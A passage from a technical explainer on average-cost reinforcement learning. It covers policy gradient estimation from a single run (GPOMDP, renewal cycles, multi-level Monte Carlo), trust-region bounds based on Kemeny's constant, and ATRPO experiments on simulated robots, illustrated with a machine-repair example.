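∇ρ = γd(∇P)V_γ + (1 − γ)(∇d)V_γ

*Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) identifies the same problem in the episodic setting. Without the factor γᵗ, the update reflects how the parameters change the value of each state but not how they change the distribution of states.

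On the original machine at γ = 0.9, the update is −0.489 and the omitted term is −0.136, which add up to −0.625. The update has the right sign and is about four fifths of the right size. On the slow machine, the update is −2.17 instead of −62.5.

With several actions or parameters, the sign can also be wrong, even when the chain mixes quickly. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) has an example that amounts to a generator that can be on or off. Running it costs 0.75 if it was off at the previous step and saves 0.25 if it was on. The policy runs it with probability p at every step, whatever it did before, so the chain mixes in one step. If γ = 0.5, p = 0.5 and the generator is initially off, the discounted cost, scaled by 1 − γ, has a derivative of 1/16 with respect to the usual parameter w, where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The update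 that weights states by d is exactly zero, so a learner following it would keep p at 0.5.

The average cost of the generator is p(0.75 − p), and its derivative at the same point is −1/16. Running the generator more often lowers the long-run average cost, although it raises the discounted cost. Here the update lies halfway between the two gradients, but it approaches the gradient of the average cost as γ rises to 1.

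### Several recurrent classes

So far every policy has had one recurrent class. If there are several, the average cost depends on where the run ends up, and decisions in transient states affect that. Lee and Ryu generalise the theorem to such problems for policies that give every action positive probability. Let ρ(s) be the expected long-run average from state s. For a run that starts from a given distribution,

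∇ρ = Σ_{s recurrent} d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) + Σ_{s transient} n(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) ρ⁺(s,a)

Here d(s) is the expected long-run share of time spent in state s, n(s) is the expected number of visits to s before the run leaves the transient states for good, and ρ⁺(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)ρ(s′) is the expected long-run average cost after taking action a in s.

A learner starts in a hallway with two doors, one leading to a state that costs nothing forever and the other to the original machine. At each step it takes the zero-cost door with probability 0.2, takes the machine's door with probability 0.1, or waits. It spends 3⅓ steps in the hallway on average and ends up at the machine in a third of runs, so the expected average cost from the hallway is 0.25/3 = 0.083. Moving probability from waiting to the machine's door replaces an expected average cost of 0.083 with 0.25, so the derivative with respect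 to that door's probability is 3⅓ · (0.25 − 0.083) = 0.556. The repair probability b affects the average cost through the recurrent states. The expected share of time in B is 0.25/3, and the derivative with respect to b is −0.208, a third of its value of −0.625 when the run starts in the machine.

Only one of the two scores matters in each state. In a recurrent state, no action can leave the state's class, so ρ⁺ is the same for every action and only the relative values differ. A run visits a transient state only finitely many times, so the costs of those visits don't affect the long-run average and only where the run ends up matters. The gradient therefore can't help choose between fitting the crated part and paying the contractor.

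*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) shows that a state can't switch from transient to recurrent as θ changes if every action always has positive probability. Such a switch would make the formula awkward. Under this condition, the chain can move from s to s′ in one step exactly when at least one action makes that move possible, so all these policies allow the same moves. With finitely many states, the allowed moves alone determine the recurrent classes. On the machine, b = 0.001 and b = 0.9 give the same classification, and only b = 0 changes it.

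In a unichain problem, the average cost is the same number ρ from every state, so ρ⁺(s,a) = ρ for every action. The derivatives of the action probabilities add up to 0, so Σₐ ∇π(a|s)ρ = 0. The sum over transient states is therefore zero, which leaves the ordinary theorem. The same argument applies to weakly communicating problems, because policies that give every action positive probability have a single recurrent class there too.

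With several classes, the extra sum is of little use to a learner with only one run, because it observes the average cost of only one class. Lee and Ryu therefore assume a simulator that can start a fresh trajectory from any state when they turn the theorem into a learning algorithm.

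## Estimating the gradient from a single run

A learner that keeps its policy fixed sees a sequence of states, actions and costs. It doesn't know d, P or Q, so it has to turn the policy gradient theorem into an average over its own record. Since ∇π equals π∇log π, the theorem becomes

∇ρ = E[∇log π(A|S) · Q(S,A)]

where S has distribution d and A follows the policy. The learner can compute ∇log π(A|S), known as the score of the action, exactly as in REINFORCE. On the original machine it is again 3.33 for repairing and −1.43 for waiting, and it is 0 while the machine works.

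Q is harder to estimate because it is an infinite sum of excess costs. Waiting costs 2.5 more than repairing, and nearly all of that difference appears within six steps. If the learner adds up the excess costs for 1,000 steps after each decision, chance breakdowns give the sum a standard deviation of about 27. The learner also needs an estimate of ρ to compute the excess, and an error of 0.01 in that estimate becomes an error of 10 in the sum over 1,000 steps. The sums for neighbouring decisions share most of their costs, so they are far from independent.

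A practical method therefore has to stop counting at some point after each decision.

### Cutting the run at one state

One option is to choose a state that the chain keeps revisiting and stop counting at the next visit. These are the cuts from the proof of the ergodic theorem, so the cycles between visits are independent, like episodes. Baxter and Bartlett credit the extension of gradient estimation to such cycles to Glynn and to Reiman and Weiss, who published their first papers on it in 1986. Marbach and Tsitsiklis developed a version that suits a learner with a single run:

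1. At a visit to the chosen state, set a vector z and a total F to zero. Let ρ̃ be the current estimate of the average cost.
2. At each step, add the score of the chosen action to z. Then add (c − ρ̃)z to F, where c is the cost of the step.
3. At the next visit to the chosen state, record F and the length L of the cycle, and start again.
4. After many cycles, divide the average of F by the average of L.

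The vector z, called an eligibility trace, is the sum of the scores since the cycle began. Multiplying each cost by z and adding the products over the cycle gives the same total as multiplying each score by the sum of the later costs in the cycle, but the learner doesn't have to store the cycle.

If ρ̃ equals ρ, the expected value of F is E[L]∇ρ. Otherwise there is a bias proportional to the error:

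E[F] = E[L]∇ρ + G · (ρ − ρ̃)

Here G is the derivative of the mean cycle length. It equals the expected sum, over a cycle, of each step's score times the number of steps left in the cycle.

On the original machine, let the chosen state be B. If the operator waits, the cycle ends after one step, and if the operator repairs, it lasts 11 steps on average. The mean length is 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 11 = 4, and its derivative with respect to b is G = 10. Every cycle costs exactly 1, so F is the score times (1 − ρ̃L). With ρ̃ = 0.25, the mean of F is −2.5, and dividing by 4 gives the true gradient, −0.625. The same calculation gives −0.5 with ρ̃ = 0.2 and zero with ρ̃ = 0. Repairs make cycles longer without changing their cost, and the benefit of a longer cycle enters the estimate through ρ̃.

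The learner can improve ρ̃ as it goes by moving it towards the observed costs. For a fixed policy, ρ̃ converges to ρ. If the policy is changing, ρ̃ lags behind ρ, so the updates don't follow the gradient exactly. Marbach and Tsitsiklis prove that the gradient still converges to zero with probability 1 under their assumptions.

Subramanian and Mahajan (2018), in *Renewal Monte Carlo*, avoid ρ̃ by treating the objective as a ratio. They work with discounted rewards and note that the approach extends to average cost. If C is the mean cost of a cycle and L̄ its mean length, then ρ = C/L̄, and the quotient rule gives

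∇ρ = (L̄∇C − C∇L̄)/L̄²

For the machine this is (4 · 0 − 1 · 10)/16 = −0.625. The denominator is positive, so the learner can follow the numerator alone. To keep its estimate of the numerator unbiased, it has to estimate L̄ and ∇C from independent data, and likewise C and ∇L̄, for example by using one set of cycles for the means and another for the derivatives.

All these estimators have the weakness that cycles can be long. Baxter and Bartlett point out that the time between visits typically grows with the number of states, and the variance grows with that time. The state in which all 100 copies of the machine work, for example, almost never recurs. A state can also become rarer as the policy improves, as B does when the operator repairs more often. A learner that can't observe the full state may also not know when a cycle ends.

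Short cycles don't guarantee a good estimate either. On the slow machine, the mean cycle from B is 4 steps, as on the original one, but only 3 cycles in 1,000 contain a repair. The learner sees about one repair per 1,333 steps, and almost all its information about the benefit of repairing comes from those cycles.

### A trace that fades

Instead of resetting z, the learner can reduce the weight of old scores. The simplest way is to keep only the last n scores. As with the difference between the two actions, recovering 95 percent of the gradient takes n = 6 on the original machine and n = 748 on the slow one. The learner has to store n score vectors, each as long as θ.

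GPOMDP, the algorithm of Baxter and Bartlett, shrinks the whole trace by a factor β at each step instead, and needs memory for only two vectors. Its name stands for the gradient of a partially observable Markov decision process, because it works even if the learner sees only part of the state. For costs that depend only on the state, it works as follows:

1. Set z and a total Δ to zero.
2. Choose an action and replace z with βz + ∇log π(A|S).
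3. Observe the cost c of the next state and add cz to Δ.
4. After N steps, divide Δ by N.

Suppose the machine is broken, the operator waits and then repairs it, and the machine works for two steps before breaking again. With β = 0.9, the trace after waiting is −1.43, and the next state costs 1, so Δ becomes −1.43. Repairing changes the trace to 0.9 · (−1.43) + 3.33 = 2.05. The next two states cost nothing, and by the new breakdown the trace has shrunk to 1.66, which the learner adds to Δ. This attributes part of the new breakdown's cost to the repair, which didn't cause it, but such errors average out over a long run.

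For a fixed β, the estimate converges with probability 1 to d(∇P)J_β, where J_β is the vector of expected costs discounted by β. The true gradient is β times this limit plus a term for the change in the shares, (1 − β)(∇d)J_β, which the discounted update also leaves out. This term vanishes as β approaches 1, even though the entries of J_β grow like 1/(1 − β). The growing part of J_β is the same for every state, so it cancels when multiplied by ∇d, whose entries sum to zero.

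On a two-state machine the estimate recovers a fraction (1 − λ₂)/(1 − βλ₂) of the gradient, where λ₂ is the second eigenvalue. As with the discounted costs, this is 0.87 for the original machine at β = 0.9, and 0.04, 0.29 and 0.80 for the slow one at β = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. (The update of −0.489 calculated earlier for the original machine is the GPOMDP limit multiplied by β.)

For larger chains with distinct eigenvalues, Baxter and Bartlett bound the relative shortfall of βd(∇P)J_β, measured along the true gradient, by a constant times

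(1 − β)/(1 − β|λ₂|)

On the two machines, the shortfall equals this ratio exactly. The bias is therefore small when 1 − β is small compared with 1 − |λ₂|, or roughly when the horizon 1/(1 − β) is much longer than the chain's memory. The printed constant is too small by a factor of 2 because of an error in differentiating √d in the proof. At β = 0.9 on the original machine, it gives a bound of 0.13, which is below the actual shortfall of 0.22. Restoring the factor raises the bound to 0.25.

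### Bias against variance

A larger β reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier, because each score then multiplies more costs that the action did not affect. The table gives the mean of the GPOMDP estimate and its approximate standard deviation after 10,000 steps.

| β | Original machine (true gradient −0.625) | Slow machine (true gradient −62.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 ± 0.01 | −0.25 ± 0.10 |
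| 0.9 | −0.54 ± 0.05 | −2.4 ± 1.0 |
| 0.99 | −0.62 ± 0.31 | −17.9 ± 8.3 |
| 0.999 | −0.62 ± 2.8 | −50 ± 47 |

For the original machine, β = 0.9 is the best of these values at this run length. Raising it to 0.99 removes most of the bias but makes the noise six times as large. On the slow machine, even β = 0.999 omits a fifth of the gradient, and the noise is almost as large as the estimate. A run of a million steps would reduce the noise by a factor of 10 but leave the bias unchanged.

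Baxter and Bartlett report that the variance grows as 1/(1 − β)², which fits the last rows of the table. Much of this variance comes from the large constant that the average cost adds to all discounted costs. Subtracting ρ from every cost, as in *Reward Centering*, removes the constant without changing the limit of the estimate. On the original machine with β = 0.99, this cuts the noise from 0.31 to about 0.07. Marbach and Tsitsiklis suggest combining a fading trace with subtraction of ρ̃ for systems with long cycles.

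A gradient estimate that is too small but has the right sign does little harm, since the learner can take larger steps. But the bias can reverse the sign when an action raises cost now and lowers it later. When costs depend on the action, GPOMDP multiplies each one by a trace that already includes that action's score at full weight. Suppose the slow machine has a repair fee of 100. A repair is still worthwhile, and the true gradient is −56. GPOMDP counts the whole fee but discounts the savings, so at β = 0.9 its estimate averages +22, and a learner following it would repair less often. At β = 0.99 the estimate is still +1.7, and the sign is correct only for β above about 0.991.

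### Experiments with GPOMDP

Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2001), in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, tested this trade-off. Their first problem had three states and two actions, so they could compute the true gradient from the fundamental-matrix formula. Even with β = 0, which counts only the next step's reward, the estimate settled within 7.7 percent of the true gradient, in a direction they could not distinguish from the true one. An optimiser using these estimates reliably reached a near-optimal policy after about 100 steps of the chain, while a simpler method that adjusted the policy at every step took about 1,000.

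In a harder problem, a telephone company had to accept or reject calls on a link with ten units of capacity. Each call used one unit, and the three types of call paid 1, 2 and 4. The best policy accepts the two higher-paying types whenever there is room, but accepts the lowest-paying type only if at least three units are free. Its average reward is 0.804, and the best policy of the chosen form earns about 0.8.

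With β = 0, training took fewer than 2,000 steps to produce a policy that accepted every call and earned an average reward of 0.784, about 98 percent of the achievable optimum. Accepting a low-reward call brings an immediate reward, while the loss comes later, when a high-reward call arrives and the link is full. At the starting policy, the gradient component for the lowest-reward calls had the wrong sign until β reached about 0.93. Training with β = 0.9 recovered about half of the remaining 2 percent but needed around 500,000 steps, and β = 0.95 recovered most of it if the runs were long enough.

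They also trained neural networks to steer a simulated puck towards a target, using β = 0.95 and a million steps for each gradient estimate. In 96 of 100 trials the network came close to the best performance. In a version where the puck had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, they used β = 0.98 and training took about 40 million steps. That number is less extreme given that a random controller needed about 10,000 steps to get out once. The puck was reset every 30 simulated seconds in the first task and every 120 in the second, so neither task shows how well the method works when a run can get stuck.

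### Why the record can't reveal the right β

Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver chose β by trial and error in these experiments, but they also describe an automatic method. The learner makes one long run and keeps a separate trace for each of several values of β. It finds the largest β whose gradient estimate is reasonably stable at the end of the run, then picks the smallest β whose estimate points within 10 to 15 degrees of that estimate. They recommend repeating this whenever the policy has changed a lot, because the mixing time may have changed too.

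They acknowledge that the method works only if the first run is long enough. Any fixed run length can be too short if the right β is close enough to 1, and they say that every automatic method has this problem.

The two production lines show why. Suppose again that only line Y has a cost and that the operator switches lines with probability 0.0001 per step. The derivative of the average cost with respect to the probability of moving back from Y to X is −2,500. But a run that starts on X has a 37 percent chance of staying there for 10,000 steps. In that case every cost is 0, so GPOMDP gives exactly 0 for every β, and the estimates agree. The run would look the same if line Y also cost nothing, and the true gradient would then be 0.

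A learner could try to estimate the mixing time first, but Dorfman and Levy (2022) note in *Adapting to Mixing Time in Stochastic Optimization with Markovian Data* that this takes a lot of data. It also has the same problem, because a run that has never left line X contains no information about how long the machine would stay on Y.

### Blocks separated by waiting periods

If the learner does know the mixing time, or an upper bound on it, it can estimate Q directly from separate blocks of the run. For a given state s:

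1. Wait for a visit to s and record the action.
2. Add up the costs of the next n steps.
3. Ignore the following n steps, then return to the first step.
4. After many blocks, average the totals separately for each action.

The average cost adds the same nρ to every total, so the learner can compare actions without estimating ρ. The waiting period makes the blocks nearly independent. On the original machine with n = 6, the correlation between the states before and after the wait is 0.6⁶, or about 0.05. The expected total is 0.90 after a repair and 3.29 after waiting. The difference of 2.38 is 95 percent of the true value of 2.5, and multiplying it by −d(B) = −0.25 gives a gradient of −0.60.

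On the slow machine, the same accuracy needs n = 748, so each block and its wait take about 1,500 steps. Only 3 blocks in 1,000 start with a repair, so the learner gets about one such block every 500,000 steps. GPOMDP makes better use of the data because it lets the sums for different decisions overlap.

Waiting also discards information. When a learner estimates the original machine's average cost, keeping only every sixth step gives a variance about 65 percent higher than using every step. Waiting helps when the learner changes its policy during the run. Dorfman and Levy describe a method by Bresler and colleagues that makes one update per mixing time and ignores the data in between. Each update then uses data nearly independent of the data used before, and for convex problems the error shrinks at the best possible rate, up to a constant.

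Guarantees for block methods can require very long blocks. Patel, Suttle and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Global Optimality for Practical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, examine PPGAE, an algorithm by Bai and colleagues that divides the run into epochs and updates the policy after each one. It splits each epoch into shorter stretches to estimate how good the actions are. For a run of T steps, the theory sets the epoch length at

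16 · t_hit · t_mix · √T · (log T)²

where t_hit is the largest value of 1/d(s) over all states and policies. Suppose we use only the current policy of the original machine, for which t_hit is 4 and t_mix is 3. The run must then have about ten billion steps before a single epoch fits into it. For the slow machine the figure is about 400 trillion. A practitioner would use much shorter epochs, but the guarantee wouldn't cover them. Patel and colleagues call the requirement practically infeasible.

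### Blocks of random length

Multi-level Monte Carlo removes the need to choose a block length that matches the mixing time. Dorfman and Levy adapted it to data from a Markov chain. The learner draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. It then runs a block of 2^J steps, or a single step if 2^J exceeds a limit. Let gⱼ be the average of some quantity over the first 2ʲ steps of the block, so that g₀ is its value at the first step. With a limit of 8, the possible estimates are as follows.

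| J | Probability | Steps | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | g₀ + 2(g₁ − g₀) |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | g₀ + 4(g₂ − g₁) |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | g₀ + 8(g₃ − g₂) |
| 4 or more | 1/8 | 1 | g₀ |

Each correction is multiplied by the inverse of its probability, so the expected estimate is the mean of g₀ + (g₁ − g₀) + (g₂ − g₁) + (g₃ − g₂). All the terms cancel except g₃, so the estimate has the same mean as an average over eight steps, although it uses 3.1 steps on average. Each doubling of the limit adds about one step to the expected length.

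Suppose a learner is estimating the average cost of the slow machine, which is 0.25, from a block that starts when the machine is broken. The average over 13 steps has an expected value of 0.98, because the machine will probably stay broken throughout. With a limit of 8,192 steps, the multi-level estimate also uses 13 steps on average, but its expected value is 0.27.

The estimate has high variance. About once in 8,000 draws, the block has 8,192 steps, and the learner multiplies the difference between two averages by 8,192. That difference is typically about 0.1, so the estimate of a number between 0 and 1 is several hundred above or below zero. Dorfman and Levy show that the mean square of the estimate grows in proportion to the mixing time, up to logarithmic factors. To compensate, they use AdaGrad, which shrinks the step size as the observed gradients get larger and also doesn't require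 the mixing time.

The estimator is useful when the learner updates the policy after every block. For a fixed policy, a plain average over the whole run is better because it is less noisy and its bias also disappears. When the policy is updated after every block, it depends on the recent states from which the next block starts, and a short block gives a biased gradient. Averaging over many updates reduces the noise but doesn't necessarily remove this bias.

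Suttle, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Exponentially Fast Mixing in Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, apply the method to the policy gradient with an actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate v of the relative values. Instead of adding up later costs, the learner computes one number per step:

δ = c − ρ̃ + v(S′) − v(S)

where S′ is the next state. If ρ̃ and v are exact, the mean of δ after an action is Q(S,A) − h(S). On the original machine this is −1.75 for repairing and 0.75 for waiting, and averaging the score times δ gives −0.625 again. Suttle and colleagues use multi-level estimates for three things: the gradient, the updates of the critic and the updates of ρ̃. Multi-level sampling can't correct a critic that is unable to represent the relative values, and their error bound has a separate term for this.

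They tested the algorithm on a 6 × 6 grid with a reward only at the far corner and blocks limited to 8 steps. The mean block length was 3.42 steps, so they compared it with an ordinary actor-critic that used fixed blocks of 3. (The mean is higher than 3.1, apparently because they drew J again whenever a block would have exceeded the limit.) On a 10 × 10 grid they raised the limit to 16 and compared the algorithm with fixed blocks of 4. The multi-level version reached the maximum reward sooner on both grids, but each comparison used only five trials and they describe the experiments as preliminary. Patel and colleagues found that it also earned more than PPGAE on a grid task. *A Sharper Global Convergence Analysis for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines the estimator with a different update rule and obtains a faster convergence rate, again without knowing the mixing time.

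These algorithms don't need the mixing time as an input, but the limit on the block length still matters. With a limit of 8 on the slow machine, a block that starts in B gives an expected average cost of 0.99, the same as an ordinary eight-step average. In the bound of Suttle and colleagues, correlated data contribute an error proportional to t_mix · log(limit)/limit. They advise a larger limit for chains that mix slowly, but a learner can follow this advice only if it knows something about the mixing time. The limit can instead grow with the planned length of the run, for example as its square root. The bias then vanishes as runs get longer, whatever the mixing time, but the learner still can't tell whether its own run is long enough.

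## How far one policy update moves the system

A gradient describes the effect of very small policy changes, but a learner takes finite steps and chooses each one using data from the old policy. The new policy visits the states in different proportions. In the machine example, extrapolating the gradient from b = 0.3 to b = 1 predicted a negative average cost because it ignored this shift. The safe step size therefore depends on how far an update can move the stationary distribution.

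### How the long-run shares respond

Suppose an update replaces π with π′. Write P, d and Z for the old policy's transition matrix, stationary distribution and fundamental matrix, and P′, d′ and Z′ for the new policy's. Multiplying d′ − d by the matrix whose inverse is Z′ gives

(d′ − d)(I − P′ + 1d′) = d′ − d′P′ − d + dP′ + (d′ − d)1d′

The first two terms cancel because d′P′ = d′. The last term is zero because the entries of d′ and of d both add up to 1. What remains is dP′ − d, which equals d(P′ − P) because d = dP. Multiplying from the right by Z′ gives

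d′ − d = d(P′ − P)Z′

Zhang and Ross take this identity from the perturbation theory of Markov chains. It holds for policy changes of any size, as long as each policy has a single recurrent class. For tiny changes, Z′ is almost equal to Z, and the identity becomes the earlier formula for ∇d.

Starting from the old long-run shares d, one step under the new policy shifts the shares by d(P′ − P). Each further step adds the same shift again while the earlier ones fade, and multiplying by Z′ gives the total. If the chain mixes slowly, the earlier shifts fade slowly, so more of them accumulate.

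Raising b from 0.3 to 0.4 on the original machine moves 0.025 of probability from B to W in the first step. The new fundamental matrix is

Z′ = [[1.2, −0.2], [−0.8, 1.8]]

The two entries in each column of Z′ differ by 2, so d′ − d = (0.05, −0.05), and the new shares are (0.8, 0.2). On the slow machine, raising b from 0.003 to 0.004 moves the shares by only 0.00025 in the first step. But the entries in each column of Z′ differ by 200 there, so the shares still move by 0.05 in the long run, even though the policy change is a hundred times smaller.

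Swapping the roles of the two policies gives d′ − d = d′(P′ − P)Z. If costs depend only on the state, multiplying this by c gives ρ(π′) − ρ(π) = d′(P′ − P)h, which is the performance difference lemma in matrix form.

### Judging a new policy from old data

The lemma says that the average cost changes by Σₛ d′(s)u(s), where

u(s) = Σₐ (π′(a|s) − π(a|s)) Q_π(s,a)

Let u(s) be the change in expected total cost from following π′ for a single step in s. A learner can estimate u from its record, but it can't estimate d′, the share of time the new policy spends in each state, before running that policy. It therefore uses the old policy's shares, d, and predicts that the average cost will change by Σₛ d(s)u(s). For the step from b = 0.3 to 0.4, u(B) is 0.1 · (0.125 − 2.625) = −0.25. The predicted change is 0.25 · (−0.25) = −0.0625, while the true change is 0.2 · (−0.25) = −0.05.

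The prediction's error is at most 2 · max|u| times the total variation distance between d′ and d, so any upper bound on that distance limits how far the prediction can be from the true value.

John Schulman and colleagues published a guarantee of this kind for discounted cost in 2015, and built the algorithm TRPO (trust region policy optimization) on it. Let D(s) be the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in s, and D_max its largest value over all states. Let d_γ(s) be the share of discounted visits that go to s under the old policy, and let u_γ be u with discounted action costs. Then

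J_γ(π′) − J_γ(π) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) Σₛ d_γ(s)u_γ(s) + (4γε/(1−γ)²) · D_max²

Here ε is the largest absolute difference between Q_γ(s,a) and V_γ(s). (Zhang and Ross print the bound without the square on D_max.) The first term is the prediction, and the second penalises moving away from the old policy. Both are zero if the policy stays the same, so a learner that minimises the right side never raises the discounted cost.

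To apply this to the average cost, we multiply by 1 − γ and let γ approach 1. The prediction then converges to Σₛ d(s)u(s), as it should. But the penalty becomes 4γεD_max²/(1−γ), and since ε tends to a finite number, the penalty grows without limit. Zhang and Ross prove that a tighter bound, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, has the same defect. Its penalty, multiplied by 1 − γ, is

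(2γ/(1−γ)) · max|u_γ| · Σₛ d_γ(s)D(s)

The table applies both bounds to the step from b = 0.3 to 0.4, with the starting state drawn from d.

| | Predicted change | Penalty, 2015 bound | Penalty, 2017 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | −0.049 | 0.49 | 0.088 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.061 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| γ = 0.999 | −0.062 | 70 | 12 |

The penalty exceeds the predicted saving in every row, so neither bound guarantees that this step helps. At γ = 0.999 the penalties are far larger than any possible average cost, which lies between 0 and 1.

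The factor γ/(1−γ) comes from a worst case in which a single different decision permanently changes the course of the run, so only the discount reduces that decision's effect over time. In the real machine, the effect of one decision shrinks by roughly half or more with every step under either policy, even without discounting.

### Kemeny's constant in place of the horizon

Zhang and Ross bound the distance between d′ and d by using the time the chain actually takes to get from one state to another. Write x for d(P′ − P), whose entries add up to 0. For different states s and s′, the entry Z′(s,s′) equals Z′(s′,s′) − d′(s′)m′(s,s′), where m′ is the mean first passage time under the new policy. The part Z′(s′,s′) is the same for every s, so it disappears when multiplied by x:

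d′(s′) − d(s′) = −Σ_{s≠s′} x(s) · d′(s′) · m′(s,s′)

For each starting state s, the numbers d′(s′)m′(s,s′) add up to κ′ − 1, which is the new policy's Kemeny's constant without the return to s. Adding up the absolute changes over all s′ therefore gives at most (κ′ − 1)Σₛ|x(s)|. Also, Σₛ|x(s)| is at most 2Σₛ d(s)D(s), because an update can't move more probability between next states than it moves between actions. Halving both sides gives

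distance between d′ and d ≤ (κ′ − 1) Σₛ d(s)D(s)

In the machine example, D(B) = 0.1, so the sum is 0.025. The new policy has κ′ = 3, so the bound is 2 · 0.025 = 0.05, which equals the true distance. But a learner doesn't know κ′ before the update, so Zhang and Ross replace it with κ*, its largest value over all policies. If the repair probability must be at least 0.3, κ* = 3.5 and the bound is 2.5 · 0.025 = 0.0625. If any positive probability is allowed, κ* rises to 11 and the bound to 0.25.

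Putting this into the error of the prediction gives the final inequality:

ρ(π′) − ρ(π) ≤ Σₛ d(s)u(s) + 2(κ* − 1) · max|u| · Σₛ d(s)D(s)

This bound has the same form as the 2017 bound, with κ* − 1 in place of γ/(1−γ). For the step to b = 0.4, the right side is −0.0625 + 0.03125 = −0.03125, so the average cost must fall by at least 0.031. It actually falls by 0.05.

A learner could choose each update by minimising this right-hand side. On the machine with κ* = 3.5, the best increase in b is exactly 0.1 every time, so seven updates take b from 0.3 to 1. On the slow machine, with a minimum repair probability of 0.003, κ* is 251 and the best increase is 0.001, so reaching b = 1 takes 997 updates. The guarantee is sound, but updates chosen this way make very slow progress on a system that mixes slowly.

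Zhang and Ross's proof supports a stronger theorem than the one they state. The penalty in their theorem averages the absolute values of the excess costs of the new policy's actions, but their proof also works with |u(s)|, the absolute value of the average excess cost. On the machine, the stated penalty exceeds the predicted saving for every increase in b, so a learner that minimised the stated bound would never change its policy.

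The inequality requires an ergodic problem. For unichain problems, where κ can be infinite, Zhang and Ross replace κ* − 1 with the largest absolute row sum of Z over all policies. For the original machine with no lower limit on repairs, this sum is 19, and the bound on the distance for the same step is 0.475, while the true distance is 0.05.

Large state spaces are a more serious problem. For 100 independent copies of the machine, κ is about 10³⁰, although the state distribution settles in seven steps. Gluzman refines the bound with an ergodicity coefficient, which is half the largest sum of absolute differences between two rows of the deviation matrix. Only differences between rows matter because x moves probability from some states to others. On a single machine the coefficient equals κ′ − 1. For the 100 copies it is below 12, because the distributions from any two starting points become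 similar within about ten steps.

### From the bound to an algorithm

No one can compute κ* for a simulated robot, so practical algorithms keep the form of the guarantee and drop the constant. TRPO minimises the predicted cost subject to a limit on how far the policy moves. It measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between new and old action probabilities, averaged over the visited states. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so limiting the KL divergence also limits total variation.

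ATRPO, the average-reward version by Zhang and Ross, repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for 5,000 steps and take the mean cost as ρ̃.
2. For each step, compute δ = c − ρ̃ + v(S′) − v(S), where the critic v is a neural network that estimates relative values.
3. Estimate how much the action at step t costs beyond the policy's usual choice, Q(S,A) − h(S), by δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, with λ = 0.95.
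4. Train the critic to move v(Sₜ) towards v(Sₜ) plus that sum.
5. Compute the update that most reduces the predicted cost while keeping the average KL divergence at or below 0.01. Shrink it if the data show that it breaks the limit or fails to help.

The algorithm differs from TRPO by subtracting ρ̃ from every cost and using no discount. Setting γ = 1 in TRPO without subtracting ρ̃ would require the critic to learn sums that grow with the length of the run. λ still limits how far ahead the algorithm looks. It leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged if v is exact, but if v is poor, costs more than about 20 steps after an action have little influence except through the critic's errors.

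The effect of a limit of 0.01 depends on the system. On the original machine, it lets b rise from 0.3 to about 0.43 in one update. The predicted saving is 0.084 per step, and the true saving is 0.063. On the slow machine, it lets b rise nearly tenfold, from 0.003 to 0.029, because repairs are so rare that the average divergence stays small. The predicted saving is 1.6 per step, more than six times the machine's average cost. Zhang and Ross advise a smaller limit for systems that mix slowly, and suggest using knowledge of the application to set it.

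They also prove a limit on how much one update can raise the average cost, but it is loose. On the original machine, where the average cost before the update is 0.25, it only guarantees a rise of no more than about 0.31. A similar argument covers average-cost safety limits, such as a maximum average speed. Earlier work had considered trust-region methods unsuitable for these limits.

### Running robots that fall

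Zhang and Ross tested ATRPO in 2021 on three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and a humanoid. Each robot had to run as fast as possible. A fall normally ends the episode, but in their version the robot received a penalty of 100 and continued from a random starting position, and the algorithm treated the move as an ordinary transition. This gives the learner an unbroken stream of data, but the simulator still resets the robot after a fall, so the robot never has to learn to get up.

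The baseline was TRPO with several discount factors and the same treatment of falls. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with ten random seeds. Every 100,000 steps, ten test runs without exploration noise measured the total reward until the first fall or for at most 1,000 steps. A second set of tests used a limit of 10,000 steps.

With its best discount factor, TRPO did as well as ATRPO on HalfCheetah, but ATRPO did much better on the other two tasks. On the humanoid, ATRPO scored 50.1 percent higher than the best TRPO in the shorter tests and 913 percent higher in the longer ones. The gap in the longer tests was mostly due to how long each humanoid stayed up. In ten long tests, the TRPO-trained humanoid fell after a median of 452.5 steps, and its longest run lasted 4,806. The ATRPO-trained humanoid completed all 10,000 steps every time. In a plot of speed over one long run, the TRPO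 policy started faster but ran erratically, and the ATRPO policy ran a little slower.

The best discount factor γ for TRPO was 0.99 on HalfCheetah and Ant but 0.95 on the humanoid. A γ of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 20 steps, which is short for a robot that has to stay upright for 10,000, so it isn't surprising that the policy neglected later falls. Raising γ did not fix this because it made training worse. Zhang and Ross also trained TRPO with the usual episodes that end at a fall, and ATRPO still clearly outperformed it.

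ATRPO requires choosing a penalty for falling instead of γ. Zhang and Ross found that the size of this penalty made little difference, except that penalties of 200 and 500 hurt performance on the humanoid. Wan and colleagues later found a larger effect when they trained discounted algorithms on the same kind of continuing task. With a penalty of 10 per fall, the algorithm SAC learned a humanoid policy that earned 8.01 per step and fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps. When SAC trained on episodes instead, the humanoid earned 6.16 per step and fell 1.4 times. Falling often was the better policy in the continuing task because the extra speed earned more reward than the falls lost. In another test, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the falls from 215 to 2.2 and hardly changed the reward before subtracting the penalty (7.64 and 7.61), though the two policies would behave very differently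 on a real robot.

### Soft actor-critic without a discount

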